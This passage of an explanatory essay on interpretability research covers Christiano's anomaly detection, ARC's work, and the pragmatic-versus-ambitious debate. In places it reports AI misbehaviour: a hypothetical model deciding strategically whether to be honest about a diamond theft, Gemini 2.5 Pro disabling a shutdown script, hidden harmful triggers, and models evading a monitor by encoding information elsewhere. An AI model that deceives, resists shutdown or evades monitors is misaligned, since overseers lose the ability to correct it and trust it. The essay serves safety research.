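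Christiano replied that one can leave out parts of an explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's score for "the diamond is safe" is the sum of its belief and a strategic adjustment. In training, the belief varies between −1 and 1, and the adjustment is always 0 because the model always decides to be honest. In a new case, the belief is −1 and the adjustment is 2, so the score is 1. An explanation that includes the model's deliberation about whether to be honest accounts for this score. A smaller explanation that fixes the adjustment at 0 accounts for the training data equally well, but predicts −1 for the new case. The method raises an alarm if any explanation that is good enough for the training data fails to account for the new score.

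This answers Varma's example but may not answer Kumar's, because a circuit with the wrong concept of "same object" might have no separate part to leave out. Christiano doubted that such a case was possible if the model really predicts the theft, and asked for a concrete one. Kumar later objected that the approach was unfalsifiable, because a counterexample would have to meet two conflicting conditions: the model knows the diamond is unsafe, and the usual explanation of its prediction still applies.

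A strict alarm will also go off in harmless cases. One commenter pointed out that a new cancer drug cannot cure a patient "for the normal reason", because there is no earlier cure to compare it with. Christiano replied that the method should be applied to a different step. The patient may be healthy for a new reason, but should still appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the camera is showing a healthy patient.

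It might also take too much computation to tell two mechanisms apart. For example, one test for whether *n* is prime checks whether *xⁿ* − *x* is divisible by *n*. Every prime passes for every whole number *x*, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Mathematicians can separate these numbers from primes with a small change to the test. Christiano knew of no case with two clearly different mechanisms and no efficient way to distinguish them. An efficient way can still be hard to find, as when someone has deliberately scrambled a circuit that computes "*A* or *B*".

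### Predicting rare failures

Anomaly detection responds only once a suspicious input arrives, but ARC also wants to predict failures that have never occurred. In the plan that Michael Winer of ARC described in June 2026, an algorithm would record the structure a model acquires during training and use it to improve a mechanistic estimate of the model's behaviour. ARC hopes that estimates of this kind will match random sampling. Researchers would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure and train the model to reduce that probability, without needing to have seen an example of the failure.

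A basketball component helps predict what a model will say about Jordan, but no cited state is enough by itself to estimate how often an unusual combination of inputs will produce a component that should not be there. That estimate requires an account of what produces the component. ARC's account could still contain parts that encode facts, and people might be unable to read it.

### Leaving the lookup unexplained

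Lawrence Chan suggested a less demanding approach in a comment on the athlete study. Chan hoped that researchers could understand the circuits that use facts without understanding how the model looks the facts up, or even knowing what all the facts are. Chan compared this to an older idea that AlphaGo's search through possible moves and its training against itself explain most of its strength at the board game Go, without an account of the networks it consults during the search.

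In the Dallas example, researchers would apply the representational standard to the two stored links and the reductive standard to the fact the model infers from them. Chan's hope depends on no dangerous ability consisting mostly of uninterpretable memorisation.

It could fail in several ways. A model might have memorised a list of phrases that trigger harmful behaviour. Researchers who understood the circuit that acts on the list would know that the danger exists, but not which phrases trigger the behaviour. A circuit might also use a fact that nobody thought to look for, such as a memorised detail that reveals a situation is a test. If researchers misread a state, as with the camera, they will misunderstand every circuit that uses it.

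The lookup might also contain some reasoning. Another commenter gave the example of someone learning base64, a code that represents data as text, in which "VA==" stands for the letter T. The learner might notice that "VA" and "T" make "VAT", and remember the code through value added tax instead of memorising it directly. If language models use such shortcuts, a lookup that researchers had set aside could depend on seemingly unrelated facts.

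### The price of a full account

Chan's proposal is attractive because full accounts take so much work. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They do not fully understand the next largest one they spent substantial effort on, which has 432. Pythia 2.8B, the model in the athlete study, is nearly 90 million times the size of the 32-parameter network.

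ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise of an explanation is no greater than the amount of selection that went into training the network. ARC's smallest example has 10 parameters, handles lists of two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. The researchers divided the possible inputs into regions and checked a few properties of the weights in each, for a total surprise of about 40 bits. This approach stops working for larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps.

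The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC's researchers worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. Three of these track the largest number so far, leaving out one of the recent numbers. This helps because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. The researchers also built a network by hand that uses this idea and is 99 per cent accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match these neurons to those in the handmade network. They would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy mechanistically as well as random sampling does.

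This criterion is stricter than the reductive standard, which requires only a derivation of one fact. Computing something from a list is also a different task from recalling athletes' sports. Even so, the results show that a partly readable mechanism can be far from a complete explanation.

| | Citing a state | Giving a full account |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model so far | Commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 parameters, by ARC's criterion |
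| Effort | As little as one pair of prompts to find the state, plus tests of what it means | A separate analysis by hand for each network |
| Usual way to fail | The state means something other than researchers think | The account remains incomplete |
| What remains unexplained | How the state arises | Where the training data came from |

One way to reduce the effort is to train networks that are easier to explain. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* and a related paper from OpenAI, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2026), describe transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections. Their circuits are small enough for people to follow, but sparser networks are less capable. Larger networks improve the trade-off between capability and interpretability, though the researchers have not yet kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions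 of non-zero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet".

### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

In 2025 and 2026, interpretability researchers argued about whether full accounts were worth pursuing. Google DeepMind's team said in March 2025 that it would give less priority to sparse autoencoders. In April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. In May, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argued that the field had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because it rests on a flawed assumption. In September, Neel Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

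That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained why their team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Features overlap, tools for separating them leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and networks compensate when researchers remove a part. Researchers had also found practical uses for very incomplete explanations, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team now starts with the simplest method that might work and measures progress with proxy tasks, which have a clear test of success and resemble problems people expect to have with future models.

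Sometimes that method requires no access to the network's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving math problems, the team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt clearly gave shutdown priority, the model always complied. This explanation meets neither standard because it cites no internal state, but it answered the question of why the model disabled the script.

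Leo Gao of OpenAI argues instead for pursuing full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal wrong assumptions that nobody knew they were making. Gao also argues that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a different kind of model. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, but points out that researchers can make progress on weaker tests and that recent circuits are much simpler than those of 2022.

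One reply to Gao argued that people could never hold in mind all the detail a model has learned from the world. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. Another reply pointed out that the pragmatic approach can fail when developers train a model against a monitor that reads a particular state, because the model may learn to encode the information elsewhere. A deeper explanation might hold up better under such training, or at least help developers correct the cause.

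In a reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo objected to the reasoning behind the change of direction. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful, so researchers who choose projects by their expected usefulness within ten years may miss the most important discoveries. Others answered that most progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) adds that when researchers must compete with methods that ignore a network's insides, work survives because it scores well, whether or not it explains the model. For example, tools that describe activations in words can report thoughts the model never had, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the description.

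Some later results favour the ambitious side. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of a model's own neurons can be as sparse as those made of learned features. Cammarata reports that ordinary design improvements made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in one image model's last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in an older model. Researchers still have to explain what thousands of neurons do together. Christopher Potts was unconvinced by Cammarata's essay, but in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* he argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them, and that AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists.

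Nanda, Engels and colleagues would let ambitious work continue but judge it by its results on practical tasks. One of Christiano's 2022 proposals would test both approaches on facts. When a model writes a story, a character may answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the answer or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. A method would be given many examples of the first kind and have to recognise the second. A probe for the right answer might be enough if the model represents that answer even while writing the wrong one. Otherwise, researchers would have to trace how the model produced the character's answer.
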